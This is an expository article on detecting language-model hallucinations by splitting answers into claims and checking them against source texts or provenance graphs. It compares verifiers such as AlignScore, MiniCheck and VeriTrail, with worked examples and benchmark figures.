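# Tracing generated claims to their sources to detect hallucinations in language models

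## What it means to trace a claim to a source

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. This procedure does not ensure that the text agrees with the documents in the prompt or with the facts, and models regularly produce fluent sentences with no basis in either, which researchers call hallucination. One family of detectors breaks an answer into separate statements, then looks for the passage that supports each one. An answer's provenance is the record of the passages and intermediate texts that it came from or could have come from.

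Such a detector needs something to compare the answer with, and an answer can pass against one yardstick and fail against another.

### Faithful to the source, true of the world

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes faithfulness, which is consistency with the source the model received, from factuality, which is agreement with what people know about the world. Usage was already inconsistent in 2022, since some authors treated the source as the fact, which makes the two words synonyms. *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of hallucination tests, attributes much of the confusion to papers that don't make clear what they compare a model's output with.

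An answer can be true and still unsupported. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but the reference text does not contain it. In *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summaries, the true statement "water is odorless" counts as a hallucination if the passage being summarized describes water as having a smell.

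A claim can also be faithful to its source and still be false. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, put an article on a personal website about a made-up hot-dog-eating contest for tech journalists in South Dakota, with Germain in first place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the result, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A faithfulness check would pass those answers because the page supports them. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, logged the case in February 2026 under the title *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog*.

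Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria down formally. Let *a* be an answer, *R* a reference text, and *R* ⊨ *c* mean that *R* gives sufficient evidence for the claim *c*. The faithfulness criterion flags the answer if

∃ *c* ∈ claims(*a*) : *R* ⊭ *c*

so a single claim without support is enough. The factual-correctness criterion flags it if

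∃ *c* ∈ claims(*a*) : *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or *c* is a specific factual claim that is untrue.

Faithfulness and factual correctness lead to different labels when a correct answer adds something true that the reference lacks, which often happens in practice. Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 model answers for factual correctness, then had other language models label the same answers by comparing them with short reference answers. The person labeled 147 of the 300 answers from one small model, Mistral-7B, as correct. When the prompt described faithfulness, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of those 147 as hallucinated. When the prompt described factual correctness, it flagged 40 of the same 147, though it now missed 17 answers that were wrong.

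Those 144 flags are mistakes only if the check was meant to test whether claims are true. When someone asks for a summary of a contract, the check should flag any statement that is not in the contract, even if it is true.

### Closed and open domain

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) distinguishes closed-domain from open-domain hallucinations. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when the user tells the model to use only a given context and the model adds information that isn't in it. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, made without reference to any particular context.

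The closed-domain problem looks easier, at least in principle, because the checker already has all the information it needs. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues on statistical grounds that some open-domain errors are unavoidable, but finds no such argument for closed-domain errors, since a checker that can compare the output with the source can filter them out. OpenAI's internal figures at the time also suggested this. GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points above its predecessor at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points above it at avoiding open-domain ones.

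Many deployed systems sit somewhere between the two. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The user's question is about the world in general, but a checker can still compare the answer with the fetched passages as if the domain were closed. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, work broadly like this. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 overviews in March and April 2026, split them into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages its overview cited. They found 11.0% of the claims unsupported. For 4.1% of all claims, the cited pages contradicted the claim or conflicted with each other. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while the cited pages described a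 loop around it without entering orbit. The other 7.0% had no counterpart in the cited text, such as a statement that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival.

The AXS claim could easily be true, so the 11.0% measures unfaithfulness rather than factual error. The figure may also be somewhat high because the crawler skipped social media and video sites. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were among the five hosts that Google cited most, and some of the missing support may have been there.

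### Claims, entailment and triples

In an invented example, a source reads, "The clinic opened in 2015. It moved to Leeds in 2019. Dr Rao directs it." When asked about the clinic, a model generates the answer, "The clinic, which opened in Leeds in 2015, is directed by Dr Rao." This answer is mostly right. To find the error, a detector first splits the answer into claims, which are self-contained statements that someone can check one at a time.

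| Claim in the answer | Closest source sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic opened in 2015. | "The clinic opened in 2015." | Supported |
| The clinic opened in Leeds. | "It moved to Leeds in 2019." | Unsupported |
| Dr Rao directs the clinic. | "Dr Rao directs it." | Supported |

The model combined the clinic's opening with its move to Leeds. Every word of the failed claim appears somewhere in the source, so a detector that only counted shared words would miss the error. If the detector had not split "The clinic opened in Leeds in 2015" into separate claims, it would have rejected the correct year along with the wrong place.

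There is no natural point at which to stop splitting a text into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) points out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" breaks into two claims but could be split further, down to "California exists". The paper instead judges an extractor by whether the text entails each claim, whether the claims together cover everything checkable in the text, and whether each claim keeps the context that its verdict depends on. Lost context is harder to notice than the other failures. For example, an extractor may produce "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which Smith backs government regulation. A checker then finds Smith opposing regulation of something else and marks the claim false, although the original sentence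 was accurate.

Errors in extracting claims carry through to every later step. Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extractors and found that the text entailed only 89.1% of the claims from the weakest, DnD, compared with 99% for the strongest two. Omissions are harder to notice. When Xu and colleagues audited their extractor on 100 overviews, only 24 of 1,379 claims were faulty, but the extractor had missed 273 facts, which no verifier could then check.

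The next step is to decide whether a passage supports a claim. Any model that does this is a verifier. One common type is the entailment model, which takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The whole clinic source, used as the premise, implies "Dr Rao directs the clinic". An ordinary reader would say it contradicts "The clinic opened in Leeds", but a strict verifier would label that pair "neither", because a clinic could open in Leeds, leave, and move back in 2019. Metropolitansky and Larson's *VeriTrail* (2025), a detection method, requires the source to strongly imply the entire claim, so that a careful reader would infer it without outside knowledge. The Leeds claim fails this standard under either label, so the difference hardly matters for detection.

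An entailment model checks a claim only against the premise it is given, so it cannot distinguish true information missing from the premise from false information. In the comparison by Valjakka and colleagues, which tested for factual correctness, more than 98% of a strict entailment model's mistakes were false alarms.

Some methods replace sentences with triples, which are facts in the form (entity, relation, entity). The answer then becomes (clinic, opened in year, 2015), (clinic, opened in place, Leeds) and (clinic, directed by, Dr Rao). Triples that share entities form a graph, and a detector can compare the answer's graph with the source's. The format makes the mismatch between "opened in place" and "moved to" easy to see. It also drops details. For example, the triple (clinic, moved to, Leeds) has no slot for 2019, so keeping the date requires another triple or a richer format.

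### What a trace can answer

People who ask where a claim came from may want different things. The most modest request is for a passage that supports the claim. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this corroborative attribution. They cite an earlier test, under which a passage *P* supports a statement *s* if a reader would accept "According to *P*, *s*". For example, "According to the source, Dr Rao directs the clinic" passes. The result doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the statement, so *P* may be a document that the model never received.

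Someone repairing a system needs to know where an error entered. This is easy when the system has only one generative step, but many systems summarise documents in pieces and then summarise the summaries. Consider a final answer that wrongly says the clinic opened in Leeds. If an intermediate summary reads "The clinic opened in 2015 and is now in Leeds", which is faithful to the source, the last step introduced the error. If the summary already says the clinic opened in Leeds, the last step copied the error. Checking the final answer against the source finds the same error in both cases, so Metropolitansky and Larson trace claims back through a provenance graph, which shows which texts were used as input to generate each text.

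The most demanding question is which sources the model used. *ContextCite* (2024), a method for answering it, describes contributive attribution as finding the sources that cause a model to generate a statement. For the Leeds claim, a search for support finds nothing, but a contributive method should point to the sentence about the move, which the model garbled.

Worledge and colleagues define both kinds of attribution in the same way. An evaluator *v*(*z*, *s*) scores how far source *s* accounts for a piece of output *z*, and the attributions are all pairs with *v*(*z*, *s*) ≥ α, for some cut-off α. The attributions are corroborative if *v* measures entailment and contributive if it measures how the output would change without *s*.

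The two scores can conflict for the same passage. If the model learned during training that Dr Rao directs the clinic, its answer may stay the same when "Dr Rao directs it" is deleted from the prompt. A method based on deletion would then give that sentence a score near zero, even though it fully supports the claim. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes this failure using a passage of software documentation whose content the model may already know. A low deletion score can therefore mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that the model did not need it.

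### Scoring a detector

Unsupported claims are usually the minority, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a detector works. A detector that approved every AI Overview claim would have been right 89% of the time.

Suppose a model generates 100 claims, of which 20 are unsupported. A detector that flags nothing labels 80 claims correctly. A detector that flags 30 claims, 15 of them unsupported, also labels 80 correctly, because it misses 5 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 15 supported ones.

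| Measure | Flags nothing | Flags 30 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | undefined | 15/30 = 50% |
| Recall | 0/20 = 0% | 15/20 = 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | (0% + 100%)/2 = 50% | (75% + 81.25%)/2 ≈ 78.1% |
| Macro F1 | (0% + 88.9%)/2 ≈ 44.4% | (60% + 86.7%)/2 ≈ 73.3% |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on unsupported claims and its accuracy on supported claims; the 81.25% in the table is 65 of 80 supported claims. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Macro F1 averages the F1 for finding unsupported claims and the F1 for finding supported claims, so a detector cannot score well by ignoring the rarer class.

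An F1 score computed for only one class can make a method look better than it is. Metropolitansky and Larson tested how well extractors recognise which sentences contain a factual claim. In their sample, 63% of sentences did. DnD had a recall of 99.6% and an F1 of 77.5%, but answering "yes" for every sentence would have given an F1 of 77.3%. DnD correctly identified only 2.7% of the sentences without a claim, so its balanced accuracy was about 51%.

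All these figures depend on a threshold, because most detectors output a score and someone has to choose how high it must be for a claim to be flagged. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one, with ties counting half. The invented set has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, so a detector that orders 1,360 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Even with a high AUROC, the number of false alarms a user sees depends on the threshold and on how rare unsupported claims are.

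## The case for checking each claim directly against the text

The simplest detector in this family needs only an answer, a source text and a verifier. It splits the answer into claims, finds the passages most likely to bear on each claim, and has the verifier judge each claim-passage pair. It needs no record of how the model reached its answer, so it works on text from any system. It also builds no graph, so it keeps details that conversion to triples can drop.

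### Where each step goes wrong

Splitting a claim into smaller ones can introduce errors. Wanner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, found that the original claim supported only 86% of the smaller claims that one splitting method produced. They recommend discarding the rest, so that the checker doesn't attribute errors from splitting to the answer.

The detector then searches for candidate passages, usually by ranking them by similarity to the claim. In the clinic example, the sentence "It moved to Leeds in 2019" never mentions a clinic, so a search may rank it too low. Even if the search finds it, a verifier given only this sentence can't determine what "it" refers to. When the search misses the right passage, the detector flags a claim that the source supports.

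Asking a language model to point to the passage that supports a claim is an unreliable alternative. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a test of such citations in which the model gets only the lines it cited and answers the same question again. The answer changed for about half of the citations.

Verifiers make mistakes even when given the right passage. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) categorized the errors of a small verifier they had trained. It sometimes approved claims because they reused the document's wording, and sometimes failed to combine facts from several sentences. On claims that required arithmetic, half of which were true, it was right 52.2% of the time, barely better than chance.

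Finally, the detector combines its verdicts. The usual rule accepts a sentence only if every part of it passes. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects a supported part with probability *r*, catches an unsupported part with probability *c*, and makes its errors independently. A sentence with *k* supported parts then passes with probability

(1 − *r*)^*k*

and the detector flags a sentence with exactly one unsupported part with probability

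1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)^(*k* − 1).

With *r* = 0.1, *c* = 0.7 and *k* = 4, only 66% of fully supported sentences pass. The detector flags 78% of the sentences with one bad part, some of them only because it wrongly rejects a supported part. Splitting therefore makes a detector stricter, which is an improvement only if the extra errors it catches are worth the extra false alarms.

### The early checkers, 2023 to 2024

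FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a generated biography into short facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. According to *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, so comparing each fact with five passages takes 130 to 205 checks. Wanner and colleagues found that the score also depends on the method used to split the text. Two FActScores are therefore comparable only if the same method produced the facts.

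AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues published the same year, uses a much smaller verifier with 355 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Such a model can read only a short text at once. AlignScore therefore cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and cuts the answer into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages the results:

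score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *M*(*d*ⱼ, *s*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of sentences in the answer, and *M*(*d*ⱼ, *s*ᵢ) is the verifier's support score for sentence *s*ᵢ given chunk *d*ⱼ. Taking the maximum makes sense because one good passage is enough to support a claim, and chunks about other things shouldn't count against it. MiniCheck also takes the maximum, over documents and the chunks of a long document, but gives each sentence its own verdict instead of averaging across sentences.

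Tang and colleagues believed that earlier small verifiers overlooked parts of a claim and had trouble reasoning across sentences, so they generated training data to address both weaknesses. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when taken together. It then wrote a document containing all of these sentences, and other versions that each left out one sentence. The verifier therefore trained on pairs of similar documents in which only one supported the claim.

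The MiniCheck paper tested its models on LLM-AggreFact, a new benchmark that combines ten sets of human-labeled claims. The largest model, with 770 million parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

Sankararaman, Yasin and colleagues (2024), in *Provenance*, used an even smaller checker for RAG answers, with about 300 million parameters. One model ranks the retrieved sentences by relevance to the user's question, and an entailment model checks the answer against the top few. They tried three ways of combining the scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several pieces of evidence. The maximum gave an AUROC of 0.81, the weighted average 0.25 and the minimum 0.23. Values so far below 0.5 mean that the last two methods usually ranked a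 wrong answer above a right one. On HaluBench, which includes questions from finance and medicine, the small checker was 65.6% accurate, compared with 87.9% for GPT-4o.

### How accurate direct checking is now

LLM-AggreFact has since grown to 11 datasets and 29,320 test claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the six best systems on its public leaderboard in November 2026 had average balanced accuracies between 77.8% and 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which they sell, combines three models and matched the leader's 79.5%. The top five entries are all "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The leader has 27 billion parameters, and a version a third of that size scored 77.8%.

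Even smaller verifiers can come close. Rao and colleagues trained one with 1 billion parameters that scored 78.1%. It writes a short line of reasoning before its verdict, and a version they trained without this step scored 57.5%. However, they trained it on the benchmark's development examples, so part of the score may reflect familiarity with these datasets. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims from outside the benchmark, it scored 64.7%.

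*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev, a commercial decision model, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable general-purpose models, on the same 495 claims. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and Astra's was 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Jev cost about $0.05 per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for Astra, but it approved 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while Astra approved only 14.1%.

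Hobbs and Hinson found the same pattern on a larger sample of 2,992 claims, in which they don't name the models:

| Verifier | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore (all three) | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

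Suppose 110 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, about the share that Xu and colleagues found in Google's AI Overviews. At the rates in the table, the frontier model would flag 268 claims, 87 of them correctly, and decision model A would flag 168, 75 of them correctly. Most flags from either model would be false alarms, so they are better suited to guiding human review than to deleting claims automatically.

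Approvals are more dependable when verifiers agree. On the full test set, the two decision models both confidently approved 5,911 claims, and 98.7% of those approvals were correct. The other four-fifths of the claims still need a closer look.

Scores on the benchmark have risen slowly since GPT-4's 75.3% in 2024, although the added dataset makes the comparison inexact. On one component, ExpertQA, GPT-4 scored 59.2% and the leading systems of November 2026 scored between 59.0% and 60.6%. Since such different verifiers score about the same, the labels or the task itself may be partly responsible for the lack of improvement.

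Other leaderboards grade the models that write the answers. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) measures how accurately models stick to supplied source material, and Google DeepMind (2025) released a broader suite of four factuality benchmarks, with 3,513 public examples, in December. Hobbs and Hinson report that in October 2026 the company Vectara's summarization leaderboard listed hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest models of four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google. The older GPT-4.1 had a rate of 5.6%, so checking is still necessary with newer models.

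### How small to cut the claims

Studies disagree about whether splitting claims improves or harms fact-checking. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2025) trace this disagreement to a trade-off between the accuracy that splitting gains and the noise it adds.

The gain comes from claims with several parts. If the evidence strongly supports two parts and contradicts the third, a verifier that checks the claim as a whole may still approve it. *CREDENCE* (2026) scores each part separately to avoid this. The news summaries in LLM-AggreFact, for example, run to several sentences and are often right except for one detail. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which checks claims part by part, caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while decision model A, which checked each summary as a whole, caught 21.

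In the same experiment, however, the part-by-part system kept only 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, compared with 88% for model A. It often rejected claims over a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail. The formula above predicts this strictness, although the system also differs from model A in using several models.

Other results are no more encouraging for splitting everything:

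- Tang and colleagues found that it changed GPT-4's score by +0.3 points and that of their best model by −1.4, while multiplying the number of checks by two to four.
- In *The Warrant Gap* (2026), splitting claims into single facts cost up to 7.4 points compared with asking a model about the whole claim. Splitting them by a fixed scheme of who, what, when, where, why and how cost up to 27.6.
- For numerical claims, *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that sub-questions lowered performance, mainly because some of them drew the model toward side issues.

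Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation for much of this. They split 399 complex rumors from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had annotators mark the evidence for each one. A language model then judged the rumors, either with each smaller claim next to its own evidence or with all the evidence for the rumor repeated after every smaller claim. Splitting significantly improved the verdicts only in the first case, and often made them worse in the second.

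So smaller claims help when they come with better-targeted evidence. That fits the results for MiniCheck, where each part of a claim was checked against the same document as the whole claim. Needing such evidence also makes splitting harder to use well, because people picked it out by hand in this experiment, while a working detector has to find it by search.

### How much evidence to read, and how much to show

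In *ETRACER*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) link each sentence of the answer to individual sentences in the source and label each pair as supporting, contradictory or irrelevant. They argue that splitting sentences into single-fact claims introduces errors and produces units that don't match how people read, while linking to a whole passage leaves the user to search for the relevant line.

To produce these links, their model reads the full answer and the full source together. They compared it with a second model, with the same design and training data, that saw only one pair of sentences at a time. Reading everything together raised the F1 for contradictions from 70.0% to 89.2%. The F1 for support rose from 72.3% to 75.6%, which is within the margin of error. Then they blocked the first model from comparing source sentences with one another. Its F1 fell by 18 points for support and by 14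 for contradictions, so the model uses the surrounding sentences even when it links to only one.

Annotators wrote nearly all the contradictions in this dataset, because only 94 occurred naturally. The model that read everything found 18 of the 24 natural contradictions in the test set, and the pairwise model found one.

Showing contradictions also changes what people notice. Chu and colleagues asked 30 participants whether each sentence of an answer was fit to cite, given its source. Among sentences with evidence both for and against them, participants correctly rejected 27.9% when they saw only the source, 23.4% when the supporting evidence was highlighted, and 51.9% when the contradicting evidence was highlighted as well. The highlights came from human annotations, so these figures show what perfect links would achieve. The small drop from 27.9% to 23.4% could be chance, but highlighting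 only the supporting evidence, as a detector might, did not help participants reject these sentences.

### Looking for evidence outside the source

A failed check shows that the source doesn't support a claim, but a reader may also want to know what is true and how the error arose. *HART* (Liang and Wang, 2026) addresses both questions. Its method starts after detection, with spans of text already marked as hallucinated.

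HART turns each span and its surrounding words into several search queries. It compares these queries by meaning with 34,943 evidence texts, then uses a second model to rerank the best candidates by processing each one together with the query. A correct piece of evidence ranked first for 80% of the spans from one language model and 75% of those from another, compared with 11% and 10% for keyword search. However, Liang and Wang had collected the evidence texts for these same hallucinations, so the pool always contained a correct text, whereas the open web may not.

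HART also assigns each span one of four types (entity, factual, logical or fabricated) and one of five error mechanisms: entity mismatch, overgeneralization, reasoning failure, context leakage or "fabrication heuristic" (making something up). The mechanism classifier was 83.3% accurate, but about 84% of the spans in the dataset are labeled "fabrication heuristic", so giving every span that label would be about as accurate. The classifier also uses only the text, which is weak evidence of what happened inside the model that generated it.

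### When the evidence is scattered

Any method that keeps only the highest-scoring passage assumes that one passage is enough to check a claim. For example, a 300-page history of the clinic might give the opening date on page 3 and the date of the move on page 250. Even if the claim "The clinic moved to Leeds four years after it opened" is correct, neither page supports it alone, so the detector flags it. Splitting the claim doesn't help much, because it is about the gap between the two dates.

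The detector can also make the opposite error and approve a claim that the text later contradicts. If page 3 says that Dr Rao directs the clinic and page 250 reports Dr Rao's resignation, the highest score comes from page 3, so the detector approves "Dr Rao directs the clinic".

The benchmark results above hardly test this. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets in LLM-AggreFact don't require a verifier to combine widely separated evidence. Only 12% of the current test claims have sources of 800 words or more. On those, Hobbs and Hinson's decision model A scored 74.7%, compared with 80.2% on sources under 200 words, though the two groups also differ in their mix of datasets. Because evidence can be scattered, some researchers turn the text into a graph first, as in GraphEval and GraphCheck.

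A simpler reply is to skip the search and give a long-context verifier the whole source. Kimi K3, an open-weights model from 2026, accepts up to 1 million tokens, according to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*. That is enough for several novels. Chu and colleagues provide a small amount of evidence for this approach. Of their 24 natural contradictions, 12 were apparent only from several sentences together. The model that read the full source found 10 of these 12, and the pairwise model found none.

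But their sources all fit within 8,192 tokens, and even a model that accepts a million tokens may miss the two sentences relevant to a claim in a long source. Metropolitansky and Larson compared direct checkers with VeriTrail on book-length sources.

Reading everything is also expensive. At the prices Do Rosario and Atef used for GPT-6 Astra, roughly $10 per million input tokens, checking one claim against a 500,000-token source costs about $5, so checking an answer with 50 claims costs about $250. Putting all 50 claims into one request would reduce the total to around $5, but the verifier would have to find the evidence for all of them in a single reading.

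## The case for recording every step and following the claim back

When a system writes its answer from its own summaries, a direct check can find an unsupported claim but not the step that introduced it.

Metropolitansky and Larson presented VeriTrail at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as a way to find both an error and the step that introduced it. Comparing the answer with each intermediate text separately is impractical, since one system they studied generated more than 100,000 of them. It would also fail for claims that rest on several intermediate texts together. The detector therefore needs a record of which texts were used to produce each later one.

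### The record as a graph

VeriTrail's input is a directed acyclic graph, which is a network of one-way links with no loops. Each node is a piece of text, and an edge from *u* to *v* means that *u* was part of the input to the step that produced *v*. The inputs of *v* are

src(*v*) = {*u* : there is an edge from *u* to *v*}

Nodes without inputs are source passages. The final answer is the node that feeds into no others, and the nodes in between are intermediate outputs. Each node has a stage number, which is never lower than that of any of its inputs.

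Ordinary RAG produces a shallow graph of this kind, with edges running from the retrieved passages straight to the answer. GraphRAG, which organizes the documents around a graph of entities, has six stages:

1. Passages of the source.
2. Entities and relationships that a model extracts from each passage, with short descriptions.
3. Merged descriptions of entities and relationships that appear in several passages.
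4. "Community reports", each about a cluster of related entities.
5. Partial answers to the user's question, each written from a group of reports.
6. The final answer.

GraphRAG's entity graph holds facts about the world, while the provenance graph holds texts and records only what went into each one.

Provenance graphs are older than language models. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on PROV-DM, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, and applies it to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by searching, using tools and storing notes. It also distinguishes influence from support, since a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. An edge in VeriTrail's graph shows only that a text was available as input, which is weaker than either relation, so VeriTrail has to judge support separately.

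### Walking back from the answer

VeriTrail starts at the final answer and works back toward the source, one claim at a time. It first splits the claim into sub-claims using Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's claim extractor. The sub-claims only help later steps find relevant evidence. The verdict applies to the whole claim, which avoids the false alarms that build up when every part must pass a separate check.

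Next, a program divides the inputs of the final answer into sentences and gives each sentence an ID. A language model returns the IDs of all sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or any sub-claim, is true or false, and summarizes those sentences. The program discards any ID that doesn't exist and looks up the rest, so the model can't invent a quotation. The model can still choose the wrong sentences or make mistakes in its summary.

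A language model then gives an interim verdict of "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive". If the evidence comes from the source, the model reads the full passage. If it comes from an intermediate text, the model reads the summary, because a sentence such as "He served as its CEO" is ambiguous out of context. When the selection step finds no sentences, the verdict is automatically "not fully supported".

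The verdict determines where VeriTrail looks next. Let *C* be the set of texts it has just checked and *E* the texts in *C* that contained evidence. The next texts to check are

- the inputs of every text in *E*, if the verdict was "fully supported" or "inconclusive";
- the inputs of every text in *C*, if the verdict was "not fully supported".

VeriTrail widens its search after a rejection because the selection step may have missed evidence. It skips texts it has already checked, but keeps source passages that contained evidence so that it can consider them in later verdicts.

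The walk ends when the only texts left are source passages that VeriTrail has already checked, and the latest verdict stands. It also ends, with the verdict "not fully supported", if nothing is left to check or if VeriTrail rejects the claim *q* times in a row, where *q* is a number the user chooses.

To locate an error, VeriTrail finds the last round that returned "fully supported" before the final rejection. It assigns the error to the stage of the intermediate texts that supplied the evidence in that round. Those texts support the claim but their source material does not, so the error probably entered when the system wrote them. If the first *q* rounds all returned "not fully supported", VeriTrail assigns the error to the final answer. It can't assign a stage if no round returned "fully supported" and at least one was inconclusive.

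### A worked example

Suppose a short history of the clinic has two chapters. A model summarizes each chapter, then writes a book summary from the two chapter summaries.

| Text | Stage | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1 | 1 | "The clinic opened in York in 2015 with one doctor." |
| Chapter 2 | 1 | "The clinic moved to Leeds in 2019. Two years later it hired a second doctor." |
| Summary of chapter 1 | 2 | "The clinic opened in York in 2015." |
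| Summary of chapter 2 | 2 | "In 2019 the clinic moved to Leeds and hired a second doctor." |
| Book summary | 3 | "The clinic opened in York in 2015. In 2019 it moved to Leeds and hired a second doctor." |

The claim to check is "The clinic hired a second doctor in 2019". In round 1, VeriTrail reads both chapter summaries, selects the supporting sentence from the second and returns "fully supported". In round 2, it reads only chapter 2, which puts the hire in 2021, and returns "not fully supported". Chapter 2 has no inputs, so the walk ends there. The last "fully supported" verdict was based on the summary of chapter 2, so the error stage is 2, and the book summary only repeated the wrong date.

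Now suppose the summary of chapter 2 had the right date and the book summary had the wrong one. Round 1 would return "not fully supported". With *q* = 1, VeriTrail would stop and assign the error to the book summary. With *q* = 2, it would read both chapters before reaching the same conclusion.

Following only the texts that contained evidence saves a lot of checking, but it can cause mistakes. If chapter 2 gave no date for the hire, and chapter 1 gave the 2019 date in a passage that its summary left out, VeriTrail would never check chapter 1 and would flag a claim that the book supports.

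In a real GraphRAG example from Metropolitansky and Larson, the final answer included the claim that problems with repairing electric-vehicle batteries contribute to weak retail car sales in China. A partial answer stated that such problems "may also contribute" to weak sales, and a community report that they influence China's electric-vehicle market. VeriTrail, with *q* = 2, rejected the claim in both rounds and attributed the error to the final answer, which had apparently merged the two statements and dropped the "may".

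### Results on books and news

Metropolitansky and Larson found no existing dataset that kept all the intermediate texts, so they built two. FABLES+ has 734 claims, 14% of them unsupported, from summaries of 22 books averaging 118,000 tokens each. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the summaries in stages. DiverseSumm+ has 560 claims, 26% of them unsupported, from GraphRAG's answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. Its provenance graphs average 114,368 nodes.

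VeriTrail was compared with several direct checkers. The retrieval method finds the source passages most similar to the claim, then uses the same model (GPT-4o) and verdict prompt as VeriTrail to judge the claim against them. Two long-context models received the whole source, though one of them, GPT-4.1 Mini, could fit only about 80% of the news articles. The other checkers were AlignScore and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. Each cell below gives the percentage for books, then for news.

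| Method | Macro F1 | Unsupported claims caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, *q* = 3 | 84.5 / 79.5 | 70.8 / 55.9 | 75.6 / 84.5 |
| VeriTrail, *q* = 1 | 74.0 / 76.6 | 86.5 / 89.8 | 44.1 / 55.1 |
| Retrieval | 69.6 / 75.1 | 69.8 / 57.5 | 39.6 / 66.4 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 62.2 / 72.1 | 60.4 / 43.3 | 29.9 / 75.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole source | 61.1 / 49.8 | 31.2 / 70.1 | 33.7 / 29.4 |
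| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole source | 60.7 / 62.9 | 17.7 / 29.1 | 68.0 / 60.7 |
| AlignScore | 59.6 / 60.4 | 61.5 / 55.1 | 26.8 / 37.6 |

VeriTrail has the highest macro F1 on both datasets. At *q* = 3, it catches about as many unsupported claims as retrieval does, and slightly fewer on news, but it raises far fewer false alarms.

A higher *q* gives a wrongly rejected claim more chances to find its evidence, but it also gives an unsupported claim more chances to slip through. The percentages imply roughly these counts:

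| | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Books, *q* = 1 | 105 | 13 |
| Books, *q* = 3 | 22 | 28 |
| News, *q* = 1 | 93 | 13 |
| News, *q* = 3 | 13 | 56 |

On the books, *q* = 3 removes 83 false alarms but misses 15 more errors, a trade many users would accept. On news it misses 44% of the unsupported claims. The best setting also depends on the measure and the sample. Balanced accuracy is higher at *q* = 1 on both datasets. On a subset with about a third of the news claims, macro F1 fell from 80.7% at *q* = 1 to 76.9% at *q* = 3 and 74.6% at *q* = 5, compared with 74.3% for retrieval.

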